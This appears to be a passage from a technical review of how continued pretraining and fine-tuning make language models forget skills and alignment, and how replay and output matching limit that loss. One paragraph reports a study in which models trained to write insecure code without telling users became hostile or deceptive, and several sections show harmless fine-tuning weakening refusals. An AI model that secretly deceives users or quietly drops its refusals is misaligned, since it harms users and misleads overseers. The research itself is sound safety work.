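Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the rise in KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, a disturbance that raises the divergence by 0.001 nats on pretraining text raises it by about 1 nat on the alignment examples. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same pull. They also report that models with more alignment training return to their pretrained behaviour faster, and that this effect is stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

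The theory fits continued pretraining only loosely. It assumes that the third dataset is much smaller than the alignment set, whereas continued pretraining usually uses a lot of text. It also assumes that the model learned all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples, arguing that a model reverts most on those whose target answers differ most from its predictions.

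### A chat model trained on Chinese text

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, gave an early demonstration with Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained it on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese at a constant learning rate of 0.00003, then compared it with the original chat model and the base model Meta built it from. To test which language the models replied in and how often their replies were repetitive, they prompted them with 2,000 matching English and Chinese sentences from TED talks. All figures in the table are percentages.

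| Measure | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts | 79.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6 | 10.3 | 55.2 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, English prompts | 84.3 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Toxic replies, Chinese prompts | 24.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Toxic replies, English prompts | 20.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
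| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| ARC | 53.0 | 53.6 | 52.0 |

Scores on knowledge tests rose or fell by at most 2.5 points, but some effects of alignment largely disappeared. On English TruthfulQA, the model lost nearly four-fifths of the chat model's advantage over the base model. With Chinese prompts, it lost about two-thirds of the chat model's advantage in avoiding repetition. With English prompts, repetition and toxicity stayed close to the chat model's levels, so most of the damage appeared in Chinese, the language of the new text.

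One of the changes was arguably an improvement. The chat model had answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English. Alignment apparently introduced this behavior, since the base model usually continued in Chinese, and training on the new text removed it. The change makes the two models' toxicity scores harder to compare, because the chat model's score on Chinese prompts probably comes mostly from English replies and the later model's from Chinese ones. The toxicity test was also originally in English.

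Li and Lee tried to protect the chat model by freezing parts of it or training only small added modules. The methods that best preserved its behaviour also often kept it from answering in Chinese. With LoRA at the usual learning rate, only 0.8% of replies to Chinese prompts were toxic, but the model answered in Chinese only 29% of the time. At ten times that learning rate, it answered in Chinese 91% of the time, but 8.0% of replies were toxic and the model repeated itself more than after ordinary training.

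### An assistant trained on company documents

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a larger loss in a newer model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, either alone or mixed with chat data. It made the chat data by having Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, so the replies were examples of the behaviour the company wanted to keep.

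The table shows percentage scores on questions about the documents and on IF-eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about the length or format of a reply.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

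Training on documents alone lowered the model's IF-eval score by 40 points. Including 30% chat data reduced the drop to 6 points, but no mixture kept the original score, and neither did chat data alone. LoRA did not prevent the drop either, and the model learned less about the documents when trained with it. During training, the IF-eval score fell, levelled off, and then recovered slightly as the learning rate declined.

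Adding replies from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat skills better than adding replies from the larger Qwen3-32B. In a related experiment on a small instruction-tuned Llama model, Marek and colleagues found that ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining data increased forgetting.

To repair the damage, Thinking Machines had the retrained model write replies to Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Training then favoured tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability. This recovered 4 of the 6 lost points on IF-eval. The score on the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no documents. Thinking Machines reports this repair only for the model that had lost 6 points, not for the one that had fallen to 45%, so it is unclear whether the method can reverse a large loss.

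Thinking Machines suggests that instruction-following is fragile because the model learned it through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies and favours those that earn a high reward. Earlier research had found that such training changes only small parts of a network. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) casts doubt on this explanation. In its experiments, the changes looked sparse only because the weights were stored at low precision, which rounded small updates away. At higher precision, the same training changed weights throughout the network, and the model performed equally well.

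### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data consist of harmless requests and helpful replies. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over public instruction datasets. They then gave the models harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies that received the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

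| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | – | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over the data did not necessarily increase it. The damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, perhaps because the original safety training covered them less well.

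Adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 250 to Alpaca lowered the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%. Qi and colleagues note that the original model learned its refusals through reinforcement learning, which a few hundred written examples may not replace.

Later models show the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, made them substantially less safe, although fine-tuning on harmful data reduced their safety more.

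In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured losses across a wider set of skills. They trained instruction-tuned models on one task at a time and tracked average accuracy on five others, two of which were safety tests. They trained one group of models on correct replies written by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell in the table gives the change in points on the trained task, then the average change on the other five.

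| Task learned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-eval) | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

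Fine-tuning on another model's replies lowered the average score on five other tests in all six cases, by up to 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning lowered that average by at most 3.4 points, and in three of the six cases it also produced a larger gain on the new task than fine-tuning did. The average does not show how much of each drop was in refusals.

### Output shift as a predictor of forgetting

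Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would explain why the two methods differ. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. They then measured forgetting on six general tests, including IF-eval. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

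$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{new task}}\Big[D\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A curve fitted to this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The quantity is useful in practice because measuring it requires no data from the earlier tasks.

They also built a small image task to test more explanations than was practical with language models. They trained a network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so a network could reach full accuracy with many different patterns of answers. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. This agrees with the evidence on curvature,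 in which the direction of a change in the weights mattered as well as its size.

They then worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the network's original predictions and fine-tuned the network on that set. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to reduce forgetting because of the answers the model ends up learning, and fine-tuning on suitable answers can provide the same advantage.

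*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* compared 23 datasets and found that larger shifts in a model's outputs correlated strongly with forgetting. It measured forgetting on five tests of science, general knowledge and programming. Each dataset held 2.5 million tokens of answers. Eighteen contained mathematics or step-by-step reasoning, and five contained code or general instructions.

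Some of this correlation may come from other differences between the datasets. The older ones appeared before the model's training cutoff, so the model may already have been trained on them, while many of the newer ones contain long chains of reasoning in an unfamiliar style. The study's second experiment avoided most of this problem by changing only the answers. Training on the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model damaged programming ability the most. Training on R1's final solutions alone did less damage, but still more than training on the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions. Both experiments used one model and one random seed.

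Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their own experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on a new task would damage old skills, and they did not test the largest models. Neither *RL's Razor* nor the comparison of 23 datasets measured refusals. A model could change little on mathematics prompts but a lot on harmful requests, so a small shift on the new task does not guarantee that the model is still safe.

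### Why a model's own answers move it less

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, two of them correct. The table compares the model's starting probabilities with two sets of training answers. One set is the model's own replies with the wrong ones removed, and the other comes from an outside writer who always uses wording B.

| Reply | Starting probability | Own correct replies | Outside writer |
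|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wording A | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Correct, wording B | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

Both sets would teach the model to answer correctly every time, but the outside writer's answers would change it much more. Training on them would replace wording A, which was correct, with one the model rarely used. Training on the model's own replies would change only how often it answers correctly, and would keep wordings A and B in their original ratio of five to one.

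The size of the shift depends only on how often the model was already right. If $p(y)$ is the starting probability of reply $y$ and $P$ is the total probability of all the correct replies, filtering gives each correct reply the probability $q(y) = p(y)/P$. The divergence is then

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{p(y)}{P}\,\ln\frac{p(y)/P}{p(y)} = -\ln P$$

In the example, $P$ is 0.6, so the divergence is 0.51 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the smallest such divergence from the starting model that any always-correct distribution can have. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar step many times, sampling from the current model and shifting probability towards the rewarded replies. They also prove that the whole process ends at the closest correct solution, but only in a simplified setting.

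Chen and colleagues explain the difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents a new task. The equivalent of fine-tuning took probability from the old curve to cover the new target, and the overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12. The equivalent of reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve to the target and left the old curve largely intact. In a simpler model with a single curve for both, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning. They argue that real language models are closer to the two-curve case.

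A model can still forget when it trains on its own replies. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct replies that the models had written before training, and this caused severe forgetting. When the models wrote fresh replies at the start of each pass over the data, they forgot little or nothing. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered replies to Tulu 3 prompts, and its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate.

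This is surprising because training a model on replies drawn from its own distribution should, on average, leave it unchanged. Thinking Machines suggests that the cause is chance variation between batches. If a model uses some phrase in half its replies, the phrase might appear in seven replies in a batch of ten, and the update then makes it more likely. After that step, the stored replies no longer come from the current model, and the differences build up. Distillation from a fixed teacher avoids this problem because the model keeps generating new replies and the target probabilities stay the same.

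### Forgetting or learned compliance

Fine-tuning may reduce refusals without causing forgetting. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests that receive an answer, so a model may learn to answer every request. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, models could still recognise harmful prompts but had become more compliant in general. This is consistent with learned compliance, but also with a hidden ability, in which a model keeps what it knows but stops acting on it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when a model that learns to answer harmless questions it used to refuse also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones.

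The content of the training data matters in emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to some unrelated questions. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Forgetting alone would not explain the difference, because the models were trained on the same answers in both cases.

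Results from training on raw text are some evidence of forgetting, because raw text contains few requests that a model could learn to obey. The company documents presumably contained nothing that taught Qwen3-8B to ignore instructions, yet its IF-eval score fell by 40 points. In the junk-text experiments, ordinary web pages also made Llama 3 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests. Li and Lee's toxicity results are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned some of the toxic language from the Chinese text.

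A control run could separate the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of an assistant on harmless requests with their answers, and another on the answers alone, as plain text. They would adjust the learning rates until both copies had the same KL divergence from the original on a separate set of harmless prompts. They would not match the copies on harmful prompts, because the experiment is meant to explain the change on those.

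Refusals should fall by about the same amount in both copies if forgetting is the whole cause, but mainly in the copy trained on requests and answers if the model has learned to comply. An instruction-following test would also help distinguish the two causes, because forgetting should weaken that skill along with refusals, whereas a model that has only learned to comply should still follow instructions well.

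The plain-text copy would also learn to continue documents instead of replying to users. It might respond to a harmful request with a rambling passage that neither refuses nor helps. Counting missing refusals would make this copy look more dangerous than it is, so the graders would need to count replies that contain usable harmful content.

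## Limiting the damage with replayed data and output matching

Replay, which mixes data like the model's earlier training data into the new dataset, protects both pretrained skills and chat skills. When Thinking Machines trained an assistant on company documents mixed with chat replies, its instruction-following score fell by 6 points, compared with 40 when it trained on the documents alone. Developers have to decide how much replay data to use, and what to use when the original data are private.

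### Replay as an added loss term

If a share $p$ of the training text is old, the loss that training pushes down is

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

Dividing the mixed loss by $1-p$ gives the new loss plus a penalty on the old loss, with weight $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. $\lambda$ is about 0.01 for 1% replay and 1 for an even mixture. Without the penalty, an update can damage old predictions without raising the training loss. The penalty adds a gradient that pushes the parameters back, and this gradient grows as they drift further.

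The penalty's weight can differ from old text's share of the tokens. By default, Marek and colleagues make each batch of old text a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so old text is a fifth of the tokens. In one experiment, they kept that share but weighted the loss on old text ten times as heavily as the loss on new text.

A simple model shows when a small share is enough. Suppose that training on new text alone would eventually move the weights a distance $d$ in some direction, and let $r$ be the curvature of the new loss in that direction divided by the curvature of the old loss. Training on the mixture settles at a distance $x$, where

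$$\frac{x}{d} = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{(1-p)\,r + p}$$

The rise in old loss grows with the square of the distance, so the part of the rise that remains is $(x/d)^2$.

| Curvature ratio $r$ | 1% replay | 5% replay | 25% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the new loss hardly depends on this direction) | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 5% |
| 1 (both losses depend on it equally) | 98% | 90% | 56% |

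The first row resembles drift, in which the language model can distinguish the two corpora and the harmful movement does little for the new text, so a light penalty prevents most of the damage. The last row resembles conflict, in which the same context needs different predictions in the two corpora, and more than half of the rise remains even with a quarter of old text. The mathematical model describes where the weights end up, but a short run moves them only part of the way there, so a share of replay that looks sufficient early on may not be sufficient in a longer run.

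Replay also reduces the extra forgetting that higher learning rates cause. When Marek and colleagues put old text in every batch of their Spanish training, they could use a high learning rate, and therefore far fewer steps, while avoiding most of this forgetting.

### What 1% replay achieves

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how little replay is enough to limit forgetting. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on the web-only version of RedPajama. They then trained each model separately on 12 parts of the Pile, using five amounts of new text (300,000 to 30 million tokens) and five shares of replayed RedPajama text (0 to 5%), for 1,500 runs in total. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out new text and measured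 its loss on held-out RedPajama pages.

They fitted this formula to the results for each part of the Pile:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{\text{old}}^{0}$ is the old loss before the new training, $D$ is the number of distinct new tokens, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. Replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

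For arXiv papers the constants are $A = 1523$, $B = 544$, $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$ and $E = 0.06$. With 41 million parameters and 30 million new tokens, the middle term is $1523 \times 175 / 430{,}000 \approx 0.62$, so the old loss rises by 0.68 nats. With 1% replay, $1+Bp$ is 6.44, which divides the middle term by $6.44^{0.74} \approx 3.97$ and leaves a rise of 0.22 nats. (These figures count $N$ in single parameters and $D$ in single tokens. The companion formula for loss on new text gives a plausible 2.16 nats in the same units.)

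The table gives the calculated rise in old loss, in nats, after training on 30 million new tokens.

| New text and model size | No replay | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, 41 million | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| arXiv papers, 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems, 41 million | 1.82 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia, 41 million | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

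Training on mathematics problems, which look nothing like ordinary web pages, does the most damage, and 1% replay prevents nearly all of it. Training on Wikipedia does little damage because Wikipedia is much closer to the original data, but replay prevents a smaller share of that damage. This pattern fits the distinction between drift and conflict.

No amount of replay removes the constant $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate, which they held constant above the final rate of pretraining. This undid some of the benefit of annealing, and annealing again at the end of the run might have recovered part of that benefit.

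According to the paper's abstract, 1% of pretraining data "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set". This is too strong for the smallest model, whose loss on arXiv papers still rises by 0.22 nats at 1%, according to the paper's formula. The claim is more accurate for the largest model, but that model had little forgetting to prevent. The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 nats on a loss of 3 nats. That is small compared with the 0.62 nats in the worked example, but nearly a third of the corresponding 0.05 nats for the largest model. The study measured only loss, not benchmark performance.

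The runs were also short. In one example, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only 600,000 tokens of old text. Bethune and colleagues then limited the old text available to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A very small amount was enough when there was little new text. With a lot of new text, the model trained on the same old passages many times and began to memorise them, and its loss on other old text rose. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens therefore needs a large supply of varied old text, even if old text makes up only 1% of the training data.

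### Replay shares in longer runs

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of spending 5% of the training compute on program code, strings of nested brackets, or patterns from a simple grid simulation. Some of their small models trained on all of this data before any ordinary text, and their loss on it began to rise as soon as the ordinary text started. For other models, the data made up 5% of every batch, and they kept improving on it until the end of training.

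In this experiment 5% was clearly enough, but the models had seen the special data throughout training, which is an easier case than protecting a finished model after a change of corpus. Stern and colleagues also did not look for the smallest share that works.

Thede and colleagues tested larger shares of replayed data in finished models, training on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text. They also tested their own method, Replay on Demand, which sets the share during training. At each step it draws twice as many passages as it needs, half old and half new. It scores each old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the start of training, and each new passage by how far the model's loss exceeds that of a specialist model trained only on the new text. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half.

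The scores of old passages start at zero, so the first batches contain almost no replay. The share of replayed text rises as the model forgets, reaching between 19% and 32% by the end of training. The method also selects which old text to replay. In the German run with Nvidia's Nemotron 12B, it drew the most vulnerable web pages up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the pool would predict, and it drew mathematics textbooks less often than their share would predict.

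The table gives results for two of the settings. The replayed data for both models came from Nemotron's pretraining data, which served as a substitute for Qwen3.5 9B's own. The benchmark drop is the average number of points lost across four groups of abilities.

| Model and new text | Replay | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on replay corpus | Benchmark drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
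| | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| | On demand (average 21%) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | None | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | 65% | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| | On demand (average 16%) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from the first 10 to 20% of replay, which barely hurt performance on the new text. Larger shares reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less from the new text in the same number of steps. Even with half or two-thirds replay, benchmark performance still dropped by about 3 points.

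Replay on Demand did slightly better than a fixed 20% replay share on legal text. On German text, Qwen lost less on the benchmarks with a fixed 17% than with Replay on Demand. Each figure comes from a single run, so these small differences are uncertain. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the share in advance, but it needs a specialist model and an extra pass over the candidate passages at every step. A smaller model can do this selection for a larger one. When Qwen3.5 35B trained on the sequence of passages that the 4B model had chosen, its benchmark scores dropped 5.0 points, compared with 9.1 without replay and 4.4 with a fixed 32%.

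Thede and colleagues also tried a method that needs no old data, averaging the weights of the original model and the model trained without replay. They judge this method mainly by loss, where it does poorly, but their benchmark results are more favourable. For Qwen on German, a merged model with 60% of its weight on the new version had a loss of 1.853 on new text and a benchmark drop of 2.0 points, while the run with 65% replay had a loss of 1.867 and a drop of 2.9 points. Yet the merged model's loss on the replay corpus had risen by 0.188 nats, compared with 0.007 for the replay run, so choosing by that loss alone would have meant rejecting the model that kept more of its benchmark performance.

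New text may also repeat older material and so act as unplanned replay. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Although the training added no old data, every model's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks stayed within one point of the original. Five of the six also improved on questions about news from before their cutoff.

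They attribute this mainly to repeated pages. Only 30 to 40% of the addresses in these crawls were absent from earlier crawls. The other 60 to 70% is an upper limit on the share of replayed data, since pages change and a model may never have trained on the earlier version. The new pages were also similar to ordinary pretraining text, so they might have done little harm anyway. Training only on pages from new addresses would separate the two explanations, though some of those pages would still be copies of older ones.

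Across these studies, the share of replayed data needed varies with the training run. About 1% can be enough for a short run on a small, distinctive dataset. For billions of tokens in a new domain or language, 10 to 20% is a more reasonable starting point. Updating a model with recent web pages may need no deliberate replay.

### When the original data are unavailable

Replaying a substitute for a model's original pretraining data can make forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so the researchers replayed text from the pretraining data of another open model, OLMo 3. With ordinary next-token training on this text, Llama forgot more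 than it did with no replay.

They then used the same OLMo passages to penalise any change from the probabilities that the original Llama gave at each position, instead of training Llama to predict the next token. This almost eliminated the forgetting.

The two methods have different targets. If $q$ is the distribution of the replayed text, $\pi$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, their losses are

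$$\text{next-token replay:}\;\; H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p_\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{output matching:}\;\; D(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The next-token loss on replayed text is lowest when the model's predictions match the replayed corpus, while the output-matching loss is lowest when they match the original model's. Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the two are equally common in that context in the substitute corpus. Next-token replay pulls the model towards 0.5 and 0.5, which adds another distribution shift. Output matching keeps it at 0.8 and 0.2, because it uses the corpus text only as input and takes its targets from the original model.

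Thede and colleagues make the same point in terms of the slope of the loss. A finished model is near a minimum of the loss on its own pretraining data, so replaying that data mostly keeps its weights near that minimum. If another source's data is used as a substitute, the loss still slopes, and the model can lower it by learning the substitute data. This may be why 17% replay removed over 90% of Qwen's rise in loss on the Nemotron corpus but only about half of the drop in its benchmark scores.

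Even so, ordinary replay of a substitute corpus helped Qwen and harmed Llama. Qwen was a base model, and its long training run did severe damage without replay, so there was a lot of harm for general text to prevent. Llama was instruction-tuned, and training on plain documents may have undone some of that tuning. Nobody has varied these factors separately. Output matching is the safer choice with a substitute corpus, but it requires more resources, either to run a second model during training or to store a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Thede and colleagues avoided it for this reason.

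The model can also generate its own replay text. When Marek and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama only the marker that opens a document, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Output matching worked as well on this text as on the OLMo passages.

When the original model generates the text, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the two losses differ only by a constant. Ordinary next-token training on the text then has the same target as output matching, but it is noisier because each position supplies one sampled token instead of the full set of probabilities. In another experiment, a 205-million-parameter model was trained on educational pages and then on mathematics. Forgetting was lowest with output matching, whether the old text was real or self-generated, and only slightly higher with next-token replay.

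Text sampled this way consists of documents, so it does little to directly protect behaviour that appears only in conversation. Protecting refusals and instruction-following requires replaying prompts that call for them, like the chat requests Thinking Machines used. Matching outputs on harmless requests alone might not preserve refusals. The Verilog experiment tested knowledge but not refusals or instruction-following, and it is the only run in the paper with a model of a billion parameters or more.

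### Choosing the teacher in distillation

Researchers also use output matching to repair a model after shrinking or converting it. Removing layers or weights damages the model, and distillation from the intact original repairs it faster than ordinary training because the original, acting as the teacher, supplies probabilities for every possible next token. Sreenivas and colleagues trained their Minitron models only on the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities and dropped the ordinary next-token loss.

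But they first adapted the original model to the new dataset, a step they call teacher correction, and the pruned model learned better from the corrected teacher than from the original. Teacher correction deliberately moves the target towards the new text, which is the opposite of what Marek and colleagues did.

The two-token example shows why both choices can be right. On new text where the tokens are equally common, a student that copies the original model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss 0.22 nats higher than one that copies a fully adapted teacher. A student distilled from an unadapted teacher learns the teacher's errors on the new text, and without a next-token loss, training does not correct them. The example is consistent with Sreenivas and colleagues' suspicion about token frequencies, which they did not test directly.

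The original model is therefore the better teacher when the aim is to preserve its behaviour. A corrected teacher is better when the student needs long retraining on a new corpus (380 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Minitron) and the original data are unavailable. However, the student may also lose whatever the teacher lost during correction. For example, the adapted Gemma that Bae and colleagues used as a teacher had already lost 1.6 points.

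The teacher can be corrected during distillation rather than beforehand. Sreenivas and colleagues also pruned the original model and distilled it from a teacher that was still adapting, and the student did about as well as one whose teacher had been corrected first.

### LoRA and forgetting

Evidence conflicts on whether LoRA, which trains only pairs of thin matrices, reduces forgetting as people often expect. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA matched full training when the matrices had a rank (width) of at least 128. On news from after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored an F1 of 0.484 before training, 0.540 after full training, and 0.525 and 0.534 with LoRA at ranks 128 and 256. On news from before the cutoff, all four versions scored between 0.530 and 0.537. LoRA learned nearly as much as full training, but full training caused no forgetting on the older news, so these results don't show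 whether LoRA reduces it.

In their experiment on mathematics, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA "learns less and forgets more" than full training. But they used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it often needs a higher rate. In earlier results, LoRA prevented most of GPT-2's decline on LAMBADA and preserved much of Llama 2's in-context learning, but it did not preserve the company assistant's ability to follow instructions.

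LoRA offers no guarantee against damage because it limits the rank of the change to each matrix but not its size, and even a rank-one change can be large enough to do serious harm. Palit and colleagues reversed most of a sudden loss of old facts by subtracting a rank-one component from each weight matrix. A LoRA module of rank one, the lowest possible, could have produced each of those components.

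LoRA's practical advantages are more dependable. Öncel and colleagues found that it saved memory but not time, and removing the module restores the original model exactly.

### Gains on the new task

Replay can also help the model learn from the new text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new material, even though that material then made up a smaller share of the stage. To reach the same loss without replay, training would have needed 1.87 times as much new data in the best case, but only 1.09 times as much for code.

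The benefit depended on how rare the new material had been in pretraining. When three-quarters of it had already appeared there, replay no longer helped. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps by slightly reducing an instability in the first few training steps and by keeping the model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset. Bethune and colleagues found support for the second explanation when they trained on 900,000 tokens of company emails. A small amount of replayed pretraining text lowered the loss on held-out emails, but too much raised it.

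Kotha and Liang repeated the test on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, using substitute corpora for replay. Accuracy at navigating websites rose by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%, and accuracy on a Basque reasoning test rose by up to 2 points. The Basque gain is small but is consistent with Elhady and colleagues' finding that adding English text improved Llama 2's answers in Basque. The runs with replay also took more steps, because the amount of new data stayed the same.

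With billions of new tokens, overfitting is less of a problem and replay has a less consistent effect on the loss on new data. In the German runs by Thede and colleagues, 32% replay lowered this loss from 1.777 to 1.753 for the largest Qwen model but raised it from 1.812 to 1.818 for the largest Nemotron model. Both models were trained on about a third less German with replay than without it.

### A procedure for testing continued pretraining

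The following procedure would show whether continued pretraining, a change to the model, or both lowered its scores.

1. Before training, fix the prompt format, the number of worked examples and the smallest drop that matters. Set aside separate questions for choosing the settings.
2. Test the original checkpoint with the same software as everything else. Published scores may come from a different set-up.
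3. Train an unmodified copy on the new corpus as a control, with the same tokens, batch size and schedule as the altered model. If the altered model learns by distillation, run a second control with distillation too.
4. Tune the control as carefully as the method under test. Stern and colleagues reproduced a reported 5.4% improvement in perplexity from special training data, then found that a better choice of starting weights improved the baseline by 9.0% and closed the gap.
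5. Add a run with replay, and another at a lower learning rate. If the original data are available, also restart training on them alone, which separates the effect of restarting from the effect of the new text.
6. At several checkpoints, including one after annealing, record the loss on old and new text together with the benchmarks. Without the old data, use a substitute corpus and also measure the KL divergence from the original model on text that the original wrote.
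7. Repeat the important runs with at least three seeds, and keep every model's answers to every question.

The scores then allow four comparisons.

| Subtract | From | To measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | Control | The effect of further training |
| Control | Altered model | The effect of the alteration |
| Original checkpoint | Altered model | What a user gains or loses |
| Control | Control with replay | What replay preserved |

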